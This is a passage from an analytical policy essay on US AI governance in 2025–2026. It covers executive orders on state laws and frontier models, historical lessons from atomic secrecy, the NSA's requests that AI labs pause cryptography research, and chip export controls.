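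| Order on state laws, December 2025 | One "minimally burdensome" national standard | State AI laws, through lawsuits and grant conditions | Its proposed federal law must spare state child-safety laws and a few others | In force |
| Order on frontier models, 2 June 2026 | Better cyber defence, early government access to models | Rules out using the order to create compulsory licensing | Voluntary review of up to 30 days | In force |
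| Trump's memorandum, 5 June 2026 | The newest models for soldiers and spies "without delay" | Biden's memorandum and the guidance under it | No censorship or unlawful surveillance; commanders stay responsible | In force |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Federal coordination so that America leads | None announced | None announced | Exists, with no stated powers |
| FRONTIER Act | A regulator that can block dangerous models | None; stronger state laws survive | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Not law |
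| MONITOR Act | The same kind of regulator | None; stronger state laws survive | Government approval before release | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | The same, with government evaluators inside companies | None; stronger state laws survive | Liability for harm to third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
| EU AI Continent Action Plan, April 2025 | Computing centres, data, skills and wider use of AI | Promises to simplify rules | Keeps the EU's binding AI Act | Current policy |

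The early American texts don't fit the critics' account well. The commission had many members from industry and asked for large sums, but it also wanted stronger oversight of the agencies that would spend the money. Biden argued that losing the technological edge would erode democratic norms worldwide, but also that misuse of AI could "undermine democratic institutions and processes". His memorandum treated safeguards as part of leading in AI. It required departments to keep lists of risky uses, train their staff and publish their rules as far as secrecy allowed.

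The main weakness of those safeguards was that they depended on the president's support, because the departments policed themselves, could grant waivers and reported to the president. Trump removed them with a signature after 19 months, writing that earlier administrations had "imposed undue bureaucracy" while competitors went ahead.

Trump's memorandum keeps some language about accountability, but its main promise on privacy is to avoid "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". That forbids only what officials already had no right to do, and AI makes much lawful surveillance far more powerful. Trump gave officials 90 days to write new rules for using AI in security systems, and these could restore some of what he removed. An annex was due by the same date, but it is classified, so the public cannot judge it. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush was leaving Americans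 exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

The move against state laws fits the critics' account much better. The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That July the Action Plan proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules, but promised not to interfere with their right to pass prudent laws. By December Trump was pursuing much of what the Senate had rejected. He told the attorney general to set up a team solely to challenge state AI laws, and told the commerce secretary to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

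This isn't an exceptional means in the full sense, because a president can't repeal a state law and the government has to win its cases in court. But a state that needs the broadband money may give in before any judge rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Presidential Executive Order on a national artificial intelligence policy framework* still listed the order as in force in mid-2026. The White House sent Congress its legislative recommendations in March, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), but the national standard meant to replace the state laws still doesn't exist.

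Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in October, the week after he met the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads the force, and its members include Vice President Vance and the treasury secretary, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission's chairman will help Clayton run it.

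The chairman's role is awkward because the commission polices companies that deceive consumers, including AI companies, and its chairman must now also help American AI dominate. The Action Plan had already called for a review of the commission's old cases to find any that "unduly burden AI innovation". However, Trump said the force would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

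The three bills show that some members of Congress don't accept the race as a reason to leave AI companies alone. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, which is longer than any of the 2026 estimates of the American lead.

In a passage that Abiri quotes, the European Commission also commits to making the EU "a global leader" in AI, but through public investment and while keeping a binding law. This shows that a government can want to lead without treating regulation as the obstacle, but not that the plan will work. European developers are well behind American ones, as critics of regulation would expect, but Europe has also had far less capital and compute. In November 2025 the Commission itself proposed to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly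 to improve competitiveness.

Britain has even less chance of winning. Aspen Digital's *Strategic Reorientation on AI Competition with China* (2025), a workshop report, advised Britain to accept that it cannot outcompete China, avoid talk of a "technology arms race" and look for common cause on AI safety.

### When an interested speaker is right

A company that profits from the race can still be right that there is one. Its warning is just weak evidence, because it would probably give the same warning anyway. In terms of odds,

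odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if true) / P(warning if false).

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that China is making a serious bid for the lead. If a company would warn of a bid 95% of the time when it was real and 90% of the time when it wasn't, its warning should raise the reader's estimate to only about 51%. A warning from a speaker who would also report a real bid 95% of the time, but would give a false alarm only 10% of the time, should raise it to about 90%. Neither warning lowers the estimate. These percentages are invented, but they show why a reader should rely more on model tests, chip shipments and budgets than on either side's lobbyists.

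Cases where people accept a conclusion against their own interests are more informative. Amodei has asked for compulsory tests that would apply to Anthropic's own models. Biden declared it a national security priority to let skilled foreigners come to work on AI, although immigration was a difficult subject for his party.

Trump's record is harder to reconcile with the claim that the race comes first. In September 2025 he imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers use to work in the United States. An administration may sincerely want to win and still care more about immigration. But if the president's views on visas can outweigh the race, then the race isn't an overriding reason to set aside a state's views on AI safety.

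### Reason or decoration

The race is a reason for a measure if the measure would noticeably change the lead and the case for it would be much weaker without a rival. The race is only rhetoric if the measure would barely change the lead and its supporters would want it even without a rival.

Protecting models from theft is the clearest case of a policy for which the race is a reason. Both presidents' memoranda include it, and it would be much less necessary if no foreign government were trying to steal models. The race can even be a reason for safety work. The Action Plan, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls for research into how AI systems work and how to control them, because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence.

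The same plan tells the government's standards agency to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. The December order says a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination may force models to give false answers. People can argue for either position on its merits, but neither has much effect on China's place in the race, so the race does little to justify them.

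The order's complaint about 50 different sets of rules is partly justified, because complying with them all could slow down American companies, especially small ones. That is a reason for a single national standard, but a strict one would end the confusion just as well as a lenient one. The order's supporters need separate evidence that strict rules would make the United States lose its lead, and the order doesn't provide any.

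The June 2026 order on frontier models is the best-documented case, because the argument about China visibly changed the text. Some officials had talked publicly of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, but the May draft and the final order both ruled out compulsory approval, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump postponed the signing, due on 21 May, saying that the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China (The Washington Times, 2026). The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The version Trump signed on 2 June cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

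Companies would probably have lost some sales under the longer review period, but the country would have lost very little of its lead, even though sixty days sounds like a lot when that lead is between two and eight months. A review delays the release of a finished model, and its developer can use that time to train the next one. A later release would also give Chinese companies less time to copy the model's answers. The review was voluntary in both versions, so any company that thought 90 days too long could have refused.

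That makes *a* very small in the earlier formula. If *a* is 0.005 and the other values are those for a country that will probably lead, the cut could justify a loss of accountability of only about 0.005. Whether the actual loss was larger depends on how many dangers testers would find between day 31 and day 90. The administration has published no evidence on this, and outsiders will find it hard to check because the order classifies the testing process.

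## Secrecy: what it protects and what it hides

The secrecy around the June order's tests may at least keep useful details from hackers. American officials similarly traded public scrutiny for security, on a far larger scale, with the atomic bomb. Historians can now read many of the secret files on the bomb and compare what officials said they were protecting with what they hid.

### Secret from the moment it existed

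Ordinarily, information becomes secret only when an official decides that releasing it would harm the country. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 reversed this. It defined "restricted data" as "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", plus data on making nuclear fuel or using it to produce power. All of this was secret until the Atomic Energy Commission, a new body of five civilians, decided that it was safe to publish. According to a Physics World review of Alex Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data*, officials could therefore treat nuclear information as "born secret", whoever produced it. Even a physicist who had never worked for the government risked prosecution for publishing their own ideas. Anyone who passed on such data intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

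Congress had started from nearly the opposite position. According to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an earlier version of the bill had a section called "Dissemination of Information", which favoured releasing nuclear information as freely as government policy allowed. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, and by August the section was called "Control of Information".

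Officials later suppressed information that was no longer secret. In March 1950 a member of the commission's staff oversaw the burning of thousands of copies of *Scientific American* because of statements about the hydrogen bomb that were all already public, according to the book review *Born secret* (2021). In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop a small magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing Howard Morland's article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and no access to restricted data, as Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* notes. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on whether an idea can be secret from birth. FAS, an American scientists' group, calls the policy "constitutionally questionable" and dates its most recent use to 2001.

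A similar rule for AI would reach much further, because private companies and universities produce most new knowledge about AI. A researcher who found a better way to train models wouldn't know whether it was legal to tell a colleague.

### What nuclear secrecy gained

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946. In 1945 he gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb's design, and on 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy. In July 1949, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date.

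Spying probably saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building an atomic bomb. The congressional committee on atomic energy estimated in 1951 that spying had saved at least 18 months, and the historian David Holloway reached a similar figure in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). If American secrecy had been perfect, the American monopoly might have lasted five or six years instead of four.

The Soviet Union probably wouldn't have tested a bomb much before 1949 even if the United States had kept no secrets, though nobody can be sure. Soviet scientists had the American design for four years before the test and spent much of that time finding uranium and building a reactor. This supports controlling scarce equipment, such as advanced chips, more than keeping ideas secret.

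The comparison fails for a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief with the bomb's design still needed uranium, a reactor and a chemical plant. Someone who copies the weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Guarding weights therefore matters more than guarding blueprints did in 1945. It also does very little harm to self-government, since voters can judge an AI policy without having the weights.

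Much of the wartime secrecy about the atomic bomb kept information from people who were no threat. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, had official access, while Harry Truman got his first full briefing 13 days after becoming president. By then Soviet intelligence had been following Western work on the bomb for more than three years. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb, and Britain tested its own in 1952. A similar law for AI would make it hard for a coalition of democracies to share the technology.

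### Lawsuits and embarrassment

Officials also used nuclear secrecy to protect themselves. Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors working for the bomb programme injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients to measure how fast the body excretes it. The results had a legitimate use in estimating how much plutonium workers had absorbed. But the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton set up in 1994, concluded in 1995 that all but one of the patients had probably not consented. These patients apparently didn't know that the injections were an experiment with no medical benefit for them.

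The committee published a memorandum of 17 April 1947 in which Colonel O. G. Haywood of the Atomic Energy Commission instructed staff to withhold any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and to classify it as secret. Haywood didn't mention the Soviet Union or any military danger. He wrote that the commission's general manager had banned further work of this kind, yet doctors in San Francisco injected the last patient that July. Because the whole subject was secret, nobody outside the programme could enforce the ban. Most Americans first heard about the injections in 1993, when the reporter Eileen Welsome identified several of the patients.

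Lawsuits can uncover abuses of this kind, but the Supreme Court made that harder in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In October 1948 an Air Force bomber carrying secret equipment caught fire and crashed in Georgia, killing nine of the 13 people aboard. The widows of three civilian engineers sued, and a judge ordered the Air Force to let him read the accident report in private. The Air Force refused, so he ruled for the widows. The Supreme Court reversed his decision 6–3. It held that if the circumstances show a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets, a judge should accept the government's claim without looking at the document.

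The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and the daughter of one of the engineers found it in 2000. The report described an engine fire and safety modifications that the Air Force had failed to make, but revealed almost nothing about the secret equipment. The families went back to court and alleged fraud. An appeals court rejected their claim in 2005, reasoning that the Air Force might have worried about exposing details of the bomber itself. That may be true, but a judge who had read the report in 1950 could have released the pages about the fire and withheld the rest.

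### Suspicion of the people who know

The American sociologist Edward Shils thought that secrecy on this scale would damage politics. In *The Torment of Secrecy* (1956), he argued that a liberal democracy needs open government, private lives for its citizens and a small amount of secrecy for defence. The early Cold War upset this balance. Americans were used to watching their government closely, so its many secrets made them anxious. Some imagined conspiracies, and politicians hunted for traitors among the people who knew the secrets. The government became more secretive, and loyalty investigations intruded on citizens' privacy.

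Members of Congress shared this anxiety. After the Soviet test, some of them argued in a top-secret session about whether they could ever trust scientists, according to *To the Grave* in the Los Angeles Review of Books. They were especially wary of the country's leading physicists, who had agreed that the Soviet explosion was real.

Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, was the most famous target of this distrust. In 1949 he chaired a committee of scientists that secretly advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Four years later William Borden, who had run the staff of the congressional atomic committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance and held a closed hearing in April and May 1954. The hearing board could read FBI files that his lawyers couldn't, and the FBI had been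 listening to his calls with those lawyers. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the commission agreed by four to one.

Oppenheimer had given security officers false accounts of a Soviet approach during the war, so the Atomic Energy Commission had some grounds for concern when it revoked his clearance. But the decision removed the best-known critic of the hydrogen bomb programme from the secret debate, and voters couldn't read his committee's advice until the 1970s. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision in December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, because the commission had broken its own rules.

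Suspicion can also help the rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the American air force. In 1950 the FBI accused him of having been a communist in the 1930s, which he denied, and the army withdrew his clearance. When he tried to leave for China, officials detained him and kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. They let him go in 1955, during negotiations over American prisoners in China. Dan Kimball, a former US navy secretary, called his treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did". In 1956 Qian took charge of a new missile research academy in Beijing, and in 1966 China launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead.

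China would probably have built missiles without Qian, since the Soviet Union supplied rockets and engineers until 1960. But the United States gave China an experienced leader for that work and never proved that he had been a spy. A measure that drives such people away lowers the chance of leading. This makes *a* negative in the earlier formula, so even a small loss of accountability could not be worthwhile.

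### The elliptic-curve seeds

People can also become suspicious when officials have nothing to hide. In 2000 the US standards agency, NIST, adopted a set of elliptic curves, equations that computers use to sign messages and agree on encryption keys. Each curve came from a seed, a starting number supplied by the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The NSA gave the seeds "with no explanation or justification", according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). If the agency had known about a weakness in a small class of curves, it could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve, giving itself a backdoor. Such fears had some basis, because the NSA did put a backdoor in a different standard, a random number generator (Cook, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, 2026).

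In October 2026 Anthropic's researchers worked out that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that started from the time on a computer's clock. The cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result and calculated how little choice this left the NSA. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or 2²⁶. If the agency could also have picked any of the first 16 suitable curves for each second, it had

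2²⁶ × 2⁴ = 2³⁰

options, or about a billion. A method that two cryptographers had proposed for planting a weakness needed about 2⁷⁰, roughly a trillion times as many.

Most specialists already trusted the curves. But Valsorda thinks that years of speculation harmed confidence in sound encryption, and the NSA could have prevented this by publishing its method at the start. The agency was innocent, but it could not prove this later because nobody could remember exactly how its engineers had made the seeds, as *A Good Day for Cryptography* (Robinson, 2026) recounts.

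### The pause in codebreaking research

By the time Anthropic solved this puzzle, the NSA was already involved in a much bigger secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the government about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies hadn't broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

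The government went public on 2 December. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other federal bodies said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA alone issued a notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat", as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports. A threat can be significant without being immediate, but readers could not tell whether the agencies meant this or disagreed. In Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026), security experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

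Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Each company had separately found weaknesses in encryption while testing unreleased models, reported them promptly and consulted the government on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. The statement doesn't name the affected encryption or mention a pause.

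*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story, cites sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such research, Anthropic since October and Google since November. VandeHei was less certain that all of them had. The NSA is also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and to demand a first look at significant findings. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Under such rules, some foreign cryptographers might be unable to read their own classified work.

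VandeHei compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. The June order made review voluntary, so if that is right, the public has been debating a milder policy than the real one. A company can in theory refuse an informal request, but it may not want to offend a government that buys its products and can regulate it.

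Sam Altman said on a podcast that codebreaking is a "huge national security issue" and that the government is right to decide who sees such work and when. VandeHei calls the NSA's intervention "smart, proactive thinking".

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts caution about publishing dangerous findings but opposes slowing the research itself. People trust an encryption system because many experts have tried to break it and failed. Nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause in America wouldn't stop an adversary from finding the same weaknesses. Goldwasser, a cryptographer, co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument doesn't depend on that. Matthew Green, another cryptographer, had already said in July that the world is replacing its old encryption,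 so this is the ideal time for AI to test the replacements (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The pause may also shorten the lead it is meant to protect. One of Reuters' sources said it had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese AI only 90 days behind. On those figures, the pause would use up about two-thirds of the lead in this field, unless Chinese researchers depend on American results.

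Milder arrangements are possible. The House Committee on Government Operations examined public cryptography and born-secret nuclear data in one report to the 1979–1981 Congress. At about that time, an academic panel proposed that cryptographers voluntarily show their papers to the NSA before publishing them. They could reject the agency's advice and continue their research.

### When a finding would arm attackers

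The best argument for secrecy is that some discoveries help attackers before they help defenders. Someone with a practical way to break common encryption could immediately read private messages or forge software updates, while hospitals and governments might need years to replace that encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their systems to newer encryption in the first half of 2027, and organisations with less money will probably take longer. In August more than 100 companies warned of "a limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

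Anthropic was more open when the danger was smaller. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so defenders did not need time to prepare before publication.

How long a secret is worth keeping depends on how soon someone else will find it. Suppose a rival has a chance q of discovering the same weakness in any month. After n months, the chance that it has done so is

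1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If a secret had a 5% chance of leaking each month, a figure invented for illustration, the chance that it had leaked would be about 26% after six months and 95% after five years. Secrecy would probably last through a six-month repair, but not a five-year one.

Defenders also have to know that something needs repair. The December warning told them to change their encryption without revealing how to break it, which is a sensible compromise. The delay before it is harder to judge. If a general warning in September would have been just as safe, defenders lost about three months. Officials could reply that they needed time to check the findings and that attackers can learn where to look even from a vague warning.

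This argument justifies withholding a method, but it is a weaker reason to stop research, because Americans who stop looking won't know what an attacker might find. The risk of theft is the better reason to pause. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work. If it can, each new discovery adds to the danger until the laboratories are secure. A pause for this reason should end when the laboratories pass a security test.

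Giving the NSA a first look creates a conflict of interest, because the agency also spies. It may be able to read foreign messages by keeping a weakness secret instead of reporting it so that it gets repaired. An agency that benefits from a weakness shouldn't decide alone how long to hide it. The NSA reportedly kept one flaw in Microsoft Windows to itself for more than five years. In 2017 a group published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and other hackers used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England.

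### Secrecy that a democracy can oversee

Most of the secrets described here lasted for decades, and it was often an outsider who exposed them.

| Secret | Who outside the agency could check it | How the public learned of it | Approximate duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium injections | Almost nobody | A reporter, then a presidential committee | 46 years |
| The *Reynolds* accident report | A judge, but the Air Force refused | Declassification, then a daughter's search | 50 years |
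| Advice against the hydrogen bomb | Cleared members of Congress | Declassification | 25 years |
| Origin of the elliptic-curve seeds | Nobody, as there was no known record | Anthropic's researchers | 29 years |
| The NSA's requests to AI companies | Not publicly known | Press reports | A few months |

A time limit on secrecy makes officials justify any further delay. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Encryption takes longer to replace, but officials could still set a date and explain in public if they missed it. The U.S. government automatically declassifies many historical records after 25 years, but not nuclear restricted data, for which the law (*42 U.S.C. § 2162*) requires continuous review but sets no general deadline. For AI, even 25 years would be far too long, because voters would learn what a government had done only long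 after it had left office.

Legislators with security clearances can check a secret programme while it is still running. The 1946 Act created a joint committee of 18 members of Congress and required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". This was a stronger safeguard than the Senate confirmation Aschenbrenner suggests for his project. But the committee became an enthusiastic supporter of nuclear weapons, and Borden had worked on its staff. Legislators who want an agency to succeed may not look hard for its mistakes, so the opposition needs seats on any such committee and its own technical advisers.

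Cleared legislators also need a way to act on what they learn. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden knew about the bulk collection of Americans' phone records but could only warn that people would be "stunned" when they found out. A leak revealed the program two years later. The Senate intelligence committee can ask the full Senate to release a secret over the president's objection, but senators have been very reluctant to use this power.

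Later disclosure can't undo the harm, but officials who expect it may behave better. Colonel Haywood might have written a different memorandum if he had known that the patients would read it within five years. Disclosure only works this way if agencies have to keep records, and the NSA apparently failed to keep them for its seeds.

A government can also keep a method secret while publishing the rules that govern it. Voters can decide whether the NSA should be able to halt research or reject a model without knowing how a model weakened an encryption system. In the summer, announcing such powers might have alerted attackers that there was something to find, but after 2 December they already knew. The NSA could now publish its requests to the companies, with their legal basis and an end date, and show the technical findings to a court and the intelligence committees.

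## Export controls: how well they work and who answers for them

Export controls rest on a public statute that Congress voted for, whereas Congress never voted on the NSA's requests to AI companies. The government publishes the rules, and their main targets are foreign buyers. Foreign companies have no right to American chips, so refusing to sell to them takes nothing from American voters. The democratic objections concern how officials make the rules and how the rules affect speech, research and foreign-born staff inside the United States.

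### A statute with few checks

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department keeps a list of goods, software and technology with military uses. A company may need a licence to export a listed item, depending on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security handles applications and consults the defence, state and energy departments. Anyone who deliberately breaks the rules risks up to 20 years in prison.

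The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 made the controls more democratic in one respect, by giving them a permanent basis in ordinary law. An earlier export law had lapsed in 1994, and for most of the next 24 years presidents kept the controls going by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year.

Congress exempted export controls from most of the procedures that American agencies usually have to follow. The government can issue most controls without publishing a draft or responding to public comments, and a company harmed by one can't ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary. Courts can still hear constitutional claims, and the executive has to notify two congressional committees before it changes the regulations. Licence applications are confidential, though Congress can ask to see them.

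Commerce has a good reason to act without notice, since Chinese companies would stockpile chips if it announced a ban two months ahead. The latest rule, on Chinese use of data centres abroad, took effect on 19 November 2026, and the public has until 19 January to comment, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The risk of stockpiling explains why comments come late, but it doesn't explain the lack of ordinary court review, because a judge examining the rule a year later would give nobody a chance to stockpile.

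It is also unclear who should answer for this rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Act gives most of this work to the commerce secretary. Congress can question the secretary, but the people who made the decisions work outside the Commerce Department, and the council's staff rarely testify.

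Official discretion can also help the companies that the controls are meant to restrain. Commerce was investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* summarises reports that Commerce paused the investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the bureau, and that it delayed blacklisting Megaspeed for months. Commerce acted on 23 November, after leaks about a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a Megaspeed executive whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Huang resigned. House committees interviewed him on 1 December, and a Senate hearing followed two days later, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Congress held people to account only because someone leaked, and outsiders can't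 tell how many other delays have gone unnoticed.

### When knowledge counts as an export

A deemed export happens when someone shows controlled technology to a foreign national, even inside the United States. If an engineer in California shares controlled chip designs with a Chinese colleague, the law treats this as an export to China, and their employer may need a licence. Permanent residents and refugees don't count as foreign under this rule, so it applies mainly to people with temporary visas.

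Export controls don't cover published information or fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. That exemption came out of a dispute between universities and the Reagan administration. In August 1982, under government pressure, authors withdrew more than 100 papers from an optics conference in San Diego. The National Academy of Sciences had already asked a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to study the problem. The panel's report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), concluded that the Soviet Union had gained a lot from Western technology but very little of it from universities or open science. The panel thought the United States would be safer if it stayed ahead through its own discoveries than if it tried to hide them.

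The Corson panel would have restricted unclassified university research only if it met four conditions:

1. The field is moving fast, and little time passes between a discovery and its use.
2. The technology has direct military uses, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
3. The rival would gain a significant military benefit soon.
4. The United States is the only source, or other countries that have the information protect it equally well.

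Much AI research meets the first two conditions, and some may meet the third. Most AI research fails the fourth, because Chinese laboratories publish important research of their own. An American company's unpublished training methods could meet all four, but companies already guard those as trade secrets.

In September 1985 Reagan adopted the panel's general approach in a directive, NSDD-189. Fundamental research was to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and the government had to classify any research it needed to keep secret. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, reaffirmed the directive in November 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks. Any president could withdraw it, but it survived that emergency. It protects less of AI research than it did of Cold War physics, because companies now do much of the leading AI research and don't intend to publish it.

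### Scientists who leave

Fear of prosecution can deter scientists from work even when the law exempts it. From November 2018 to February 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic spying. Like export controls, it was meant to keep technology from China, and prosecutors charged several academics with hiding Chinese funding or jobs.

Yu Xie and colleagues studied its effects in *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), using the Asian American Scholar Forum's survey of 1,304 scholars of Chinese descent at American universities. The survey ran from December 2021 to March 2022. Some 72% did not feel safe as researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying again. Yet 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

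The researchers also tracked where scientists worked, using the addresses on their papers. Among scientists of Chinese descent who had started their careers in the United States, departures were about 75% higher after the initiative began, and about two-thirds of those who left went to China.

The survey was not a random sample, and frightened people may have been more likely to answer it. The migration figures compare the years before and after 2018, a period that also included the pandemic and active recruitment by Chinese universities. So the study shows that many scientists were afraid, but not how many left because of the China Initiative. A comparison with Indian-born scientists in the same fields would help separate the causes.

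Even a modest effect would matter for AI. The think tank MacroPolo found that about as many of the top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degrees in China as in the United States. If stricter treatment drives some of the Chinese-educated researchers to Chinese laboratories, the United States loses part of the lead that the controls were meant to protect.

### Code as speech

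Officials find it harder to control something that people can write down. Until 1996, American law classed strong encryption software as a munition. When Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method with its source code, the State Department required an arms export licence. He sued in 1995, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled, by two votes to one, that source code can be speech and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that there was no court review of their decisions. The 2018 Act still restricts court review.

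The ruling in *Bernstein v. United States* never became binding precedent, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed most of the encryption rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never settled whether source code is protected speech. That April, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the Constitution does protect source code as speech. A ban on publishing AI code would probably face the same free-speech challenge. It would be harder to argue that model weights are speech, because people don't read those billions of numbers to learn ideas.

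The old rules also exposed Americans to a security flaw meant for foreigners. American companies had been allowed to export encryption only with short, weak keys, and many web servers still accepted those keys in 2015, 15 years after the government stopped requiring them. That March, researchers announced FREAK, an attack that tricked a browser and a server into using a weak key, which an attacker could break for about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of the servers that browsers trusted were vulnerable at first. Logjam, announced in May, exploited a similar weakness in about 8% of the top million websites.

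The comparison with encryption applies to proposals to build tracking into every advanced chip. Nvidia has warned that such features could give hackers a way in. The company has a commercial reason to oppose them, but the encryption case makes the warning plausible. The comparison doesn't apply to most AI controls, because refusing to sell a chip doesn't weaken the chips that Americans use.

### Four years of chip controls

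In October 2022 the United States stopped selling China its best AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gave military and humanitarian reasons, including nuclear and hypersonic weapons design and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also cited a broader aim from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which national security requires the United States to keep its leadership in science and technology. That premise could justify controls on almost any advanced product.

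In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that would also have covered some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. The Trump administration also blocked sales of the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip, to China in April 2025, then allowed them again in July.

On 2 December 2025, Anthropic's head of national security, Chhabra (2025), urged senators to keep Nvidia's H200 chip from China in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. Six days later, Trump approved its sale there. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a study for the Council on Foreign Relations. A January 2026 rule capped sales volume, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated the cap at up to 850,000 H200s. The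 Institute for Progress (IFP) thought the rule could allow a million chips in total, about four times what China could make that year after adjusting for computing power.

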